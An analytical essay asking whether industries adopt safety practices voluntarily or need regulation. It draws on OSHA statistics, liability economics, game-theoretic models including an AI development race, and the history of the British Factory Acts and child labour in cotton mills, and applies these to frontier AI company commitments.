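# Whether voluntary safety norms emerge without regulation: evidence from industrial history and its bearing on AI

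## The question and how history can answer it

A voluntary safety norm is a safety practice that firms adopt, or promise to adopt, without a legal duty to do so. Carmakers, chemical companies and nuclear plant operators have all adopted some. Economists, historians and lawyers disagree about whether competition, rising productivity and an industry's own rules eventually make products and workplaces safe, or whether the state has to require safety measures. An early version of this debate concerned children in British cotton mills, and a current one concerns frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models.

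Those companies made many of their safety promises without any law requiring them to. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) lists several sets of these promises, including the commitments that 15 companies made to the White House in 2023 and the pledges from the 2024 Seoul summit. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on AI governance, the leading laboratories have invested more in safety than any law required. They also define what safety means, judge whether they have achieved it, and revise their promises when they choose.

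Nobody can yet observe how that arrangement will turn out, so writers on all sides draw comparisons with older industries. City Journal, a magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, offers the self-policing of American stockbrokers as a model for AI. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review note, draws on steamboat explosions. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) attributes much of a thousandfold improvement in aviation safety to regulation. These comparisons depend on the history behind them, much of which rests on weak inference.

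### Two accounts of where safety comes from

On the market account, people buy more safety as they grow richer. Workers want extra pay for dangerous jobs, so an employer who removes a hazard can pay lower wages. W. Kip Viscusi, an economist at Vanderbilt University, supports this account with American figures in *Job Safety*, an article in Econlib's encyclopedia. Between 1933 and 1970, disposable income per head roughly tripled and deaths at work fell from 37 to 18 per 100,000 workers. Both changes came before the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace inspectorate created by a 1970 Act. Viscusi puts the extra pay for risky work at about $245 billion a year, compared with $149 million in OSHA penalties in 2002, and cites estimates that OSHA's rules cut injuries by 4% at most. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky (1980), in *Richer is Safer*, saw the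 same link over a longer period, with wealth and safety rising together almost without exception from 1870 to 1970.

If that is right, law mostly ratifies what firms already do. Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2024), from an economics blog, says that growth makes an old practice unwelcome, people begin to abandon it, and government then legislates and takes the credit. A post on Econlib (2008) went further, claiming that workplaces would be about as safe if government did not intervene. Viscusi's own article does not support that, since it also reports that workplace deaths would rise by 27% if workers' compensation, the insurance that employers carry for injured staff, were removed and not replaced. That insurance depends on state law, so part of the evidence for the market account is evidence for one kind of law over another.

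On the compulsion account, even well-meaning employers may neglect safety, because precautions cost money and a firm that pays for them alone has higher costs than its rivals. In 1863, 26 Staffordshire pottery firms, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, petitioned for "some legislative enactment" on the treatment of children in their trade, which they said they deplored but could not end by any agreement between manufacturers. Marx cites the petition in *Capital Volume One* as evidence that competition binds the individual capitalist whatever his intentions. Economists now call this a collective action problem, in which all firms would gain if all were careful, but each gains by being careless. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes AI in the same terms.

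Like the potters, leaders of American aviation sought regulation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recounts that they championed the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they thought aeroplanes could not reach their commercial potential without federal safety standards. The Boston Fed's *Accidents Will Happen* notes that American employers resisted workplace safety laws less than one might expect, and suggests this may be because a rule that bound every firm removed the disadvantage of being careful. Petitions for regulation are still weaker evidence than they look, since a large, established firm may welcome a law because it burdens small rivals more.

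Both accounts can accept that rich societies are safer than poor ones and that some firms move before any law requires it. They disagree about laggards, the firms slowest to adopt a safety practice, and about externalities, harms to people outside the transaction whose cost the firm does not bear. A steelworker can at least ask for more pay, but a family living beside a chemical plant has no wage to negotiate. Even for workers, the Economic Policy Institute's *Risk without reward* denies that pay fully compensates for the risk.

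### Between voluntary and compulsory

The words "voluntary" and "compulsory" hide a range of arrangements. Seven of them matter here, in rough order of how much the law does.

- *A single firm's practice.* One company takes a precaution on its own initiative: a carmaker fits seat belts before any law asks for them.
- *An industry code.* This is self-regulation, rules that an industry writes and polices for its own members: a trade association sets rules for storing chemicals and can expel a member that ignores them.
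- *A code with outside audits.* The industry still writes the rules, but members submit to third-party audits, checks by a body the firm does not control: an independent laboratory examines each member's plant.
- *Insurers' conditions.* An insurer refuses cover, or charges more for it, until the firm meets a standard: a boiler insurer sends its own engineer before it signs the policy.
- *Liability.* The law makes a firm pay for harm after it has happened: a railway compensates the widow of a brakeman.
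- *Mandatory disclosure.* The law makes a firm reveal facts about safety without requiring any particular level of it: American employers have had to report injuries and illnesses since 1973.
- *Inspected legal standards.* This is binding regulation, legal safety duties backed by inspection and penalties: the American Steamboat Act of 1852 told inspectors to test boilers under water pressure.

Outside audits should be listed separately because someone other than the firm does the judging. *Beyond Training* (2026), which rates ways of governing AI, makes the same distinction. It defines self-regulation as standards that the participating firms set and that reputation and contracts enforce, and it excludes independent auditors.

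Real arrangements often combine several of the seven. American stockbrokers answer to FINRA, a private body whose binding rules need government approval. Lawfare finds that the Frontier Model Forum, an association that includes most leading AI companies, lacks FINRA's statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests another combination for AI, in which the state would require developers to buy insurance and the insurer would become the centre of the industry's self-regulation.

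Laws vary just as much. The Steamboat Act of 1838 required inspectors to make sure that boilers were safe but, as *Boiler Wrecks* points out, never defined "safe". A strict private code with on-site audits may constrain a firm more than a statute like that. It therefore matters which form of rule an industry had at a given date, not only whether it had a law.

### Why before-and-after comparison misleads

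American workplace deaths fell from 18 per 100,000 workers in 1970 to 8 in 1993, and Secretary of Labor Robert Reich credited OSHA with the whole drop. The economists Thomas Kniesner and John Leeth objected in the libertarian Cato Institute's *Cato Handbook for Congress* (1997). They likened such claims to those of a doctor who arrives two weeks into a patient's recovery and takes credit for it. The Economic Policy Institute has since made a similar claim. It notes that the death rate in construction fell from 25 to about 11 between the 1980s and 2009, and says the 1970 Occupational Safety and Health Act played an essential role.

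In a hypothetical industry, accidents start at 1,000 in year 0 and fall by 5% every year. A safety law takes effect at the end of year 10, and accidents keep falling by 5% a year. The average drops by 40%, from 762 accidents a year in the decade before the law to 456 in the decade after it. Crediting the law with this drop would be an error, because the law had no effect. The 5% annual decline that was already under way before the law is called the prior trend.

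A law that works changes the series. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in a standard text on research design, describe the two most common forms: a change in level, where the numbers drop at once, and a change in slope, where they start to fall faster. The table shows the invented industry in three cases: the law has no effect, it causes a single extra cut of 20% after which the old trend resumes, or it steepens the decline from 5% to 8% a year.

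| Year | No effect | Change in level | Change in slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 (law takes effect) | 599 | 599 | 599 |
| 11 | 569 | 455 | 551 |
| 15 | 463 | 371 | 395 |
| 20 | 358 | 287 | 260 |

All three columns show a large fall after year 10. The law's effect is the difference between a column and the "no effect" figure beside it, which in year 20 is about 70 accidents for the change in level and nearly 100 for the change in slope. *Creating effective interrupted time series graphs* recommends showing this difference by extending the earlier trend past the law as a dashed line and comparing it with what happened. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, also recommend deciding beforehand what shape of effect to expect, because an analyst could otherwise search the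 series for a bend and attribute it to the law.

The same calculation can be applied to OSHA. The death rate fell from 37 per 100,000 in 1933 to 18 in 1970, or about 1.9% a year, and then to 8 over the next 23 years, or about 3.5% a year. Had the earlier rate of decline continued, the 1993 figure would have been about 11.5. So the prior trend accounts for roughly two thirds of the drop that Reich credited to OSHA, and the remaining third needs some explanation. Kniesner and Leeth point to safer technology and the move from assembly lines to office work, and they cite a study by Richard Butler that found no significant OSHA effect after allowing for other factors. They may be right. But their death rates alone refute Reich's claim without showing that OSHA had no effect, and a calculation from three dates is crude.

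Before-and-after comparison can also understate a law's effect. If accidents had been rising by 3% a year and a law stopped the rise, the decade after it would look worse than the decade before. This is hard to rule out for American injuries, as opposed to deaths. Kniesner and Leeth cite the lack of a downward trend in injury rates after 1973 as evidence against OSHA. That is a poor result if rates had been falling before the agency existed, but an improvement if they had been rising. The earlier trend is uncertain because, according to the Boston Fed, reliable injury figures begin only in 1973.

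Extending a trend is a guess. Firms tend to make the cheap improvements early, so a 5% decline might have faded on its own, and if a law kept it going, the data would show no change in the trend. A comparison group, such as a neighbouring country without the law, helps. But Kahn-Lang and Lang (2018) warn that the fact that two groups moved in parallel before a law only suggests that they would have stayed parallel without it.

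### Who signs up, and when

Codes raise a further problem, because firms choose whether to join them. Suppose five careful firms have two accidents a year each, five careless firms have six each, and only the careful firms sign a safety code. Members then have a third as many accidents as non-members because of selection, even though no firm has changed what it does. Selection can also work in the opposite direction, because a free rider, a firm that benefits from an industry's good reputation without doing what earns it, has its own reasons to sign.

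Studies of inspections also face selection bias, because inspectors tend to go where there have been accidents or complaints, so the workplaces they visit are more dangerous than those they skip. According to a summary of research on OSHA inspections (2014), ordinary statistical comparisons can therefore be highly inaccurate. California's inspectorate, however, chose some workplaces at random. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower compensation costs. This is strong evidence about the effect of inspecting a firm already subject to the law. It doesn't show the effect of introducing a law in an industry that had none, and Victorian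 mills were not selected at random to come under the Factory Acts.

Timing can also mislead, because the threat of regulation may lead firms to act before a law is passed. City Journal quotes the law professor Aram Gavoor, who favours self-regulation for AI, as saying that companies govern themselves "in part to stave off federal or state intervention". If the invented industry had expected its law and fitted new guards in years 8 to 10, accidents would have dropped early. A believer in the market account would attribute that drop to the prior trend, and the dashed line drawn from it would then be too low and hide the law's effect. *Interpreting pre-trends as anticipation* (Malani and Reif, 2015) uses American reforms of injury lawsuits to show that the choice between anticipation and prior trend greatly changes the estimated effect of a law. Bills, inquiries and company letters can help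 to distinguish the two, as can the behaviour of firms in places where nobody was proposing a law.

### Four questions

Gunningham and Rees (1997) argue in *Industry self-regulation* that self-regulation can be effective in at least some contexts. If they are right, we need to find out which contexts, and that requires asking the same questions about every industry, from cotton mills to AI companies.

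1. *Was safety improving before the law?* An answer needs a series that starts well before the law and measures the same thing throughout. Often none exists. For British child labour, You (2025), in *Child labour and industrialization*, reports that historians working from different sources disagree even about the direction: Jane Humphries, using working-class autobiographies, finds that it intensified during the Industrial Revolution, while Clark Nardinelli, using parliamentary inquiries, finds an early decline.

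2. *Did voluntary measures reach the laggards?* An industry's average can improve while its worst firms stay as they were. How much that matters depends on the hazard. A careless match factory mainly poisons its own workers, whereas *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* warns that a single careless AI developer could devastate the whole industry.

3. *What did the law add?* The measure is the gap between the record and the continued trend. The date to count from is the one on which inspectors could enforce a definite standard, which may fall years after the first statute.

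4. *What other pressures were at work?* Insurers, courts, trade unions, newspapers, new machinery and the threat of regulation can all move firms, often in the same decade as the law. Where they did, the record may support only a range for the law's share, and in some industries the range will be wide.

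## What economic theory predicts

### The case for markets

Adam Smith argued in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that unpleasant work has to pay more than pleasant work, or too few people will do it. He reported that a Newcastle coal miner on piece rates commonly earned about twice the wages of ordinary labour. But he thought that danger did not raise wages when workers hoped to escape it by courage and skill, and that young men went to sea despite such hazards. He said pay was high in trades that people knew to be very unhealthy.

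Later economists turned this into a general theory of the wage premium for risk. If a hazard kills one worker a year in a firm of 10,000, and each worker would accept $500 less in annual pay to have it removed, then removing it saves the firm $5 million a year in wages. A firm that cares only about profit will do so if it costs less than that. On this view, making work safer could save employers the extra pay for risk that Viscusi estimated.

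Customers can exert the same pressure. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) defines a product's "full price" as what the buyer pays plus the accident losses the buyer expects to bear. Suppose a water heater costs $200 and has a 1% chance of flooding the house and doing $5,000 of damage, so its full price is $250. A $10 valve cuts the chance of a flood to 0.2% and the full price to $220. Buyers who can see the difference will choose the heater with the valve, so competition pushes every maker to fit one.

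A firm that responds to these incentives buys safety until the last unit costs as much as it saves in wages, damages and lost output. In Shavell's notation, it chooses its spending on care, *x*, to minimize *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, where *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident and *h* is the harm. The table applies this rule to a hypothetical sawmill, where each blade guard costs $1,000 a year and an accident causes $10,000 of harm.

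| Guards | Chance of an accident in a year | Guards plus expected harm, if the mill bears all $10,000 | The same, if the mill bears only $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | $8,000 | $4,000 |
| 1 | 50% | $6,000 | $3,500 |
| 2 | 32% | $5,200 | $3,600 |
| 3 | 21% | $5,100 | $4,050 |
| 4 | 15% | $5,500 | $4,750 |

A mill that pays for all the harm from its accidents fits three guards, which leaves a 21% chance of an accident. The third guard saves $1,100, but a fourth would save only $600, less than it costs. Economists call this the efficient level of care, because preventing more accidents would cost more than the accidents do. Someone who thinks employers owe workers every protection they can afford will disagree that three guards are enough, and accident statistics cannot settle the disagreement.

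Rising incomes and better technology can both lead the mill to install more guards. If workers grow richer and value their safety twice as highly, so that an accident counts for $20,000 instead of $10,000, a fourth guard saves $1,200 instead of $600, and the mill installs it. The mill also installs it if an accident still counts for $10,000 but the price of a guard falls to $500. Either change would reduce accidents without any law, which is how the market account explains a decline that began before regulation.

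### When the rule fails

These results depend on the firm bearing the full cost of the harm it causes. In the last column the mill bears half, so it fits only one guard. The chance of an accident rises from 21% to 50%, and the combined cost to the mill and everyone else rises from $5,100 to $6,000.

Hidden risks are one reason a firm may escape part of the cost. Suppose buyers know how often heaters flood on average but cannot tell one maker's from another's. A firm that fits the valve has to charge $210 for a heater that looks no safer than its rivals' at $200. Shavell shows that no firm will then spend anything on care unless the law makes it liable. If buyers also underestimate the average risk, they buy too many heaters. Strict liability makes a firm pay for every flood it causes, which corrects both problems because the price then includes the expected damage. Under a negligence rule,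 only careless firms pay, so makers fit the valve, but buyers still underestimate what a heater will cost them.

Workers face the same difficulty, since they don't ask for extra pay to breathe dust that seems harmless. Askell and colleagues argue that customers cannot judge the safety of a complex AI model any better than they can judge that of aviation software, and that the developer may not be able to judge it either. Waiting to see which products fail is a poor method when a single failure might be catastrophic.

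In theory, even workers with weak bargaining power will get safety measures that they value at more than the cost, so long as wages can adjust. If a machine guard costs $60 per worker and each worker values it at $100, even the only employer in town gains by fitting it and cutting pay by $80. The argument fails if pay cannot fall because it is already at subsistence or a legal minimum. It also fails if someone else bargains for the person at risk, as when parents hire out a child. And workers who need every dollar for food will put a low value on guards, so the market will supply few of them. Economists can call that outcome efficient given the workers' poverty, but many people who favour regulation object to the poverty itself.

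Harm to outsiders is a clearer market failure. A 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens concerned a brake fault that, as Askell and colleagues note, could have injured pedestrians and other drivers as well as the owners. Liability can make a firm take harm to outsiders into account, provided the firm has the money to pay damages.

Firms often don't have enough assets to pay for the harm they cause. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like a liability of $30,000. He imagines an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The utility may build the plant when it should not, and then spend too little on safety. The last column of the sawmill table also describes this case, if the mill owes $10,000 for an accident but owns only $5,000.

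A negligence rule works better on poor firms, because a firm that takes proper care owes no damages. If the courts expect three guards, the mill with $5,000 will fit all three, since they cost $3,000 and free it from liability, while fitting only one has an expected cost of $3,500. But if the mill had only $3,000, its cheapest choice would be to fit none, at an expected cost of $2,400.

Insurance helps less than it might. A firm with $30,000 in assets that buys $100,000 of cover spends 70% of its premium on losses it would never have paid, so it may choose not to insure. Shavell adds that insured firms take proper care only if the insurer can observe what they do. An insurer can easily check whether a safety device is in place, but if it cannot tell how well a utility trains its operators, the utility has less reason to train them well.

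### Liability or regulation

When markets provide too little safety, the state can make firms pay for harm after an accident or require precautions beforehand. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983; journal version 1984) gives four considerations for choosing between them: who knows more about the risk, whether firms could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

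Firms usually know more than regulators about their own risks and how to reduce them, which is a reason to prefer liability to regulation. A regulator who requires a precaution has to know what it costs and how much it helps. Under strict liability, a court has to measure only the harm, and the firm can work out the cheapest way to avoid it. But the state can know more than firms when a hazard shows up only in studies of thousands of people that no single firm would pay for.

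Regulation has an advantage over liability when firms can't pay for the harm they cause, since an inspector can require a safety guard even in a mill that could never pay for an injury. A tax on risk can also work. In Shavell's example, a firm with $100,000 releases pollution that has a 1% chance of doing $1 million of harm. The firm could pay at most a tenth of the damages, but it could pay a tax equal to the expected harm of $10,000.

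Firms may also never be sued. Someone who has lost $100 will not spend $200 on a lawsuit, even if the prospect of one would have led the injurer to take a $1 precaution that made the accident very unlikely. When victims do sue, courts have traditionally held a firm liable only if it more likely than not caused the harm. If four factories are equally likely to have caused a cancer, each has a 25% chance of being responsible, so none is held liable.

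Running the American liability system costs a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim, according to estimates that Shavell cites. But a court examines a firm's conduct only after someone has been harmed, whereas an inspector has to check careful and careless firms alike. Shavell (2012) argues that this gives negligence law a built-in advantage over regulation in enforcement costs.

He thinks it is broadly sensible that, in practice, courts mainly handle ordinary accidents and regulators mainly handle large hazards to health or the environment. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), he finds that using both is generally best because each covers some of the other's gaps. Regulators lack information, and liability does not reach firms that cannot pay or that nobody sues.

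### A game between two firms

Competition can also discourage safety, even if the firms together would bear the full cost of accidents. In a simple example, two firms earn 10 each, and safety costs a firm 3. If only one firm skips safety, it can sell sooner or at a lower price, and it takes 4 from its rival. Each unsafe firm also costs each firm 4 in expected accident losses, because an accident frightens customers away from the whole industry. Each cell shows firm A's profit first and firm B's second.

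| | B is safe | B is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A is safe** | 7, 7 | −1, 10 |
| **A is unsafe** | 10, −1 | 2, 2 |

A earns 3 more by skipping safety, whatever B does. It earns 10 instead of 7 if B is safe, and 2 instead of −1 if B is unsafe. B is in the same position, so both skip safety and earn 2 each, though each would earn 7 if both were safe. This is the kind of collective action problem that the Staffordshire potters described in 1863. Good intentions do not solve it, because if A pays for safety alone out of conviction, A loses money and B's product is as dangerous as before.

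A penalty solves this problem if the expected fine for skipping safety exceeds 3. If an inspector catches one offender in ten, the fine has to be more than 30. Both firms have a legitimate reason to ask for such a law, because it leaves them better off: each earns 7 and neither pays the fine.

Firms may also stay safe without a law if they deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose each firm stays safe until the other cheats, then never trusts it again. A firm that cheats gains 3 once but loses 5 every year afterward, because it earns 2 instead of 7. If it values next year's profit at *δ* times this year's, those losses add up to 5*δ*/(1 − *δ*), which exceeds the gain of 3 whenever *δ* is above 3/8. Most established firms give the future more weight than that.

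But this result holds only if each firm can see when the other cheats. If B takes an extra round to notice, A collects the gain twice before the punishment starts, and the required weight rises from 0.375 to about 0.61. If B never notices, no weight is enough. Outside audits matter because without them, firms have to take each other's compliance on trust. Cooperation also breaks down if both firms know which round is the last, because neither can punish cheating in that round. Both will therefore cheat in it, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first.

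If accidents harm only outsiders, the firms no longer bear accident losses, so they earn 7 each if both are safe and 10 each if neither is. If only one is safe, it earns 3 and its rival earns 14. Skipping safety now gains a firm 7 instead of 3, so at a 10% chance of detection the fine has to exceed 70 to deter it. More importantly, the firms have no shared interest in safety. Repeated dealings and mutual trust help firms reach an outcome they both want, and here they both want to be unsafe. Outsiders then bear the losses of 16 that the two firms used to share.

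Real industries fall between these versions. An airline crash scares passengers away from other airlines, so airlines share some interest in safety. A factory that slowly poisons a river may not hurt its competitors. The theory therefore predicts that self-regulation will work best where one firm's accident hurts the others and where members can see each other's conduct.

### Acting before a law, or asking for one

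Even firms with no shared interest in safety may act if they expect a law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this as a three-stage game, using pollution as the example. Firms first choose how much to clean up voluntarily. The public sees this and decides whether to bear the cost of organising a campaign for stricter rules, which the firms would lobby against. Finally, the firms produce and sell under whatever rules result.

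Firms can prevent a campaign for regulation by voluntarily doing just enough to make it not worthwhile. If a law would give residents cleaner air worth 10 to them and campaigning for it would cost them 4, a voluntary clean-up worth slightly more than 6 is enough to stop them from campaigning. How much firms do depends on the cost of organising a campaign. If that cost is very high, there is no threat of a campaign and firms do nothing. As it falls, they do more. If it falls too far, they may give up on voluntary measures, because preventing a campaign has become more expensive than fighting the law.

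Under certain conditions, both sides do better than they would under a law imposed on firms that had done nothing voluntarily, because they avoid a political fight. But Maxwell and colleagues also find that politics produces weaker rules than the public interest requires, because each citizen is tempted to leave the campaigning to others, and that voluntary action may fall even further short. They also assume that voluntary measures are binding, for example because a firm has built them into its plant. If a firm can withdraw a promise, it could make one while campaigners are organizing and drop it after they disband.

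One study examined 17 toxic chemicals that American law did not then limit. Releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, and were lower per dollar of output in states where more people belonged to conservation groups. The difference between states fits the idea that firms respond to the threat of regulation, but the study is weaker evidence about what caused the overall fall. The figures begin in 1987, when a federal law first made firms report their releases, so we can't tell whether releases were already falling, and the reporting law was itself a form of compulsion.

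Maxwell and colleagues offer two explanations for why releases were also related to income. Richer people may want a cleaner environment, as the market account holds, but they may also be more active in politics. If they are, wealth makes firms cleaner partly by increasing the threat of a law, and we cannot tell from a correlation between income and safety which account is right.

Experiments on voters, activists and officials support the idea of pre-emption more directly. According to *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, fairly modest voluntary programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking stricter rules, most strongly when every company in the industry took part. Whether this is a good outcome depends on how much safety the programme delivers. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) raises the possibility that government-sponsored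 programmes are weak tools that governments turn to after the threat of regulation has failed because opposition blocked anything stronger.

Some firms want regulation. Innes and Sam (2008) list encouraging tighter standards that "raise rivals' costs" as one motive for voluntary environmental measures. If a new rule required every firm to have a safety office that costs $1 million a year, a company with sales of $500 million would spend 0.2% of its revenue on it. A competitor with sales of $5 million would spend a fifth of its revenue and might close, and its customers would then go to the larger company.

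This motive can be hard to tell from a sincere wish for safer products, since both lead firms to ask for regulation. In 2018, for instance, Microsoft called for rules on facial recognition. Askell and colleagues explain that safeguards against misuse may cost a company more than they earn if no rule prevents the misuse and nobody can hold the company liable for the harm. But a large company might also expect to bear the cost of such rules more easily than a start-up. The content of the proposed rule gives some indication of the motive, because a firm that wants only to stop careless rivals from undercutting it has no reason to prefer a high fixed cost to one that rises with output. A rule that incumbents sought for selfish reasons may still prevent accidents, so knowing the motive is not enough to judge whether the law worked.

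### The race to build AI first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a contest that only one team can win, whereas both firms in the two-firm game can stay in business. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn level of capability and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's level of safety.

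A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The width of the range from which teams' capabilities are drawn is *μ*. When *μ* is large, capability mostly determines who wins, and a team gains little by cutting corners on safety.

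Suppose none of the *n* teams knows any team's capability, including its own. Reducing safety by a small amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by *μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* times *e*. But there is a 1 in *n* chance that the team would have won anyway and has added risk for nothing. The two effects balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), and teams choose full safety if that figure is 1 or more. So safety falls as enmity and the number of teams rise. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, for a basic case and three variations.

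| | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams instead of two | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| *e* = 0.5 instead of 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| *μ* = 2 instead of 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In this model, it is always safest for teams to know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risk, and so does a leader that learns a rival is close behind. But knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own, as it is when enmity is 0.5. Adding teams usually increases the danger, but can reduce it when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

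These percentages illustrate how the incentives work and are not forecasts. The model has no customers, courts or inspectors, and it assumes that any added safety slows a team down. It also assumes that the race happens only once, so nobody can punish a reckless competitor later. On the other hand, it treats a disaster as equally bad for every team. Teams that expected others to bear the losses would have even less reason to be careful.

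Askell and colleagues accept that a race to the bottom is possible but question whether AI companies have to be in one. Being first may not be worth so much, because a company that enters later can learn from the leader's research and knows more about the market and the rules. The race may also have no end point, and competing for years to stay ahead would give companies time to build trust and to retaliate. Pharmaceutical firms also gain from speed, but Askell and colleagues think they have most likely avoided a race to the bottom because regulation, liability, self-regulation and customers together make unsafe drugs expensive to sell. This argument relies partly on binding law, so it does not support leaving safety to the companies.

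"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" names five things that make cooperation more likely: confidence that others will cooperate, a larger gain when all do, a smaller loss for a firm that cooperates alone, a smaller gain for a firm that cheats, and a worse outcome when everybody cheats. Confidence is not enough by itself in the two-firm game, because firm A earns 3 more by skipping safety whatever firm B does. But if two safe firms won enough public trust to raise their profits from 7 to 11 each, A would do best to match B's choice. It should then choose safety if it thinks B is at least 75% likely to do so. If a firm that was safe alone earned 1 instead of losing 1, perhaps through government contracts reserved for careful firms, a 50% chance would be enough.

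Askell and colleagues recommend openness between companies, while Armstrong and colleagues warn that information about rivals can be harmful, but they are concerned with different information. A leading company that learns a rival's system is nearly as good may be tempted to cut corners, whereas one that has proof the rival is testing its system properly has a reason to do the same. In practice, one disclosure may reveal both how good a system is and how well it is being tested.

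Askell and colleagues also admit that their game simplifies reality. Companies can be more or less careful, may neglect safety unintentionally, and may disagree about whether somebody has broken an agreement, leaving no clear breach to punish. They add that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a game played once. A company that expects to be decisively ahead within a year has little reason to care how its rivals will respond later.

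## Child labour in British cotton mills and the Factory Acts

Britain's early cotton mills depended on children. In 1788, children made up two-thirds of the workers on powered machinery in 143 water-powered mills, according to a survey cited in *Child Labor and the Division of Labor in the Early English Cotton Mills* (Galbi, 1997). Many water-powered mills stood in remote valleys where labour was scarce, so owners took in pauper children from parish workhouses as apprentices and gave them food and lodging instead of wages. Steam engines later let owners build in towns and hire the children of local families. Sir Robert Peel, a mill owner, MP and father of the future prime minister, told a parliamentary committee that children of seven often worked 13 or 14 hours a day.

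Parliament passed its first law on child labour in cotton mills in 1802 but created no paid inspectors until 1833. We can therefore compare what mill owners did voluntarily, what they did under weakly enforced laws, and what changed when inspectors arrived.

### From unpaid visitors to paid inspectors

| Act | Main limits | Who enforced it |
|---|---|---|
| 1802 | Pauper apprentices in cotton and woollen mills: 12 hours a day, no night work | Magistrates and unpaid visitors |
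| 1819 | Cotton mills: no workers under 9; 12 hours a day under 16 | Magistrates |
| 1833 | Most powered textile mills: no workers under 9, except in silk; 9 hours a day and 48 a week under 13; 12 hours a day under 18 | Four paid inspectors |
| 1844 | Minimum age lowered to 8; usually 6½ hours a day under 13, with 3 hours of school | Inspectors and sub-inspectors |
| 1847 | 10 hours a day for women and young people | Inspectors and sub-inspectors |

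The 1802 Act passed easily because MPs saw it as part of the poor law, which already made the state responsible for pauper children. It required magistrates to appoint two visitors to the mills, one of them a clergyman. According to Innes's *Origins of the Factory Acts*, a House of Lords committee found in 1819 that magistrates had gradually stopped appointing visitors, the remaining visitors rarely reported, and owners increasingly failed to register their mills. Peel, who had promoted the Act, was one of the few who still registered. Hutchins and Harrison (1911), in *A History of Factory Legislation*, give the magistrates a little more credit, since some did inspect. But those who did often found children who lived with their parents and so weren't covered by the limit on hours, which applied only to apprentices.

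The 1819 Act covered these children too, but again left enforcement to magistrates, who relied on informers. An informer could claim half of any fine, but only the workers could see what happened inside a mill, and a worker who gave evidence against an employer could not get another job in the district. An 1825 Act excused owners if a parent declared that a child was old enough. That year an anonymous investigator toured the towns around Manchester and found that mills generally kept children in at mealtimes to clean the machinery, so they ate in snatches while cotton dust fell around them.

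Parliament admitted in section 17 of the *Factories Act 1833* that owners had evaded the earlier laws partly because there were no officers "whose special Duty it was to enforce their Execution". The new inspectors could enter any working mill by day or night, question people under oath, issue binding rules and try offenders themselves. But there were only four for the whole United Kingdom, and Parliament gave them no money for the schools that the Act required children to attend. One inspector, Leonard Horner, received an attendance certificate signed with a mark by a schoolmaster who admitted, when Horner asked him to read it aloud, that he couldn't read.

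The 12-hour limit for young people had a loophole, because an owner could choose any 12 hours between 5.30 in the morning and 8.30 at night. Some owners kept their young workers at the mill for the full 15 hours and gave them breaks at different times. An inspector who found a boy at his machine in the evening could not tell whether he had rested in the afternoon. The 1844 Act tried to close this loophole by counting every young worker's hours from the time the first of them started. Some owners returned to staggered breaks in the late 1840s, and Parliament did not set a fixed working day for women and young people until 1850. The 1844 Act also introduced rules on fencing machinery and set up the half-time system, in which children under 13 typically worked either before or after the midday meal and spent the other part of the day at school.

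### Owen, the Gregs and the owners who wanted a law

Robert Owen went further at his New Lanark mills in Scotland than any law of his time required. He told Peel's committee in 1816 that he employed no children under ten and had gradually cut the working day from 14 hours to 12, including an hour and a quarter for meals. Macmillan's *Working Families and Children* quotes his view that employing younger children was "injurious to the children, and not beneficial to the proprietors". He said workers with shorter hours started more promptly and broke less thread, and he expected his yarn to cost no more to make by the end of the year than it had before.

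If Owen was right, other owners could have copied him at almost no cost, and according to the market account, competition should have spread his methods. A few employers did have similar standards. Richard Arkwright, son of the pioneer of the water-powered mill, also employed no children under ten. But when Owen called a meeting of textile manufacturers in Glasgow, they cheered his proposal to petition against the cotton tax and rejected his proposal on working hours. Owen then took a bill to London that would have set a minimum age of ten, limited everyone under 18 to 10½ hours a day, and provided for paid inspectors. Parliament removed nearly all of this before passing the 1819 Act.

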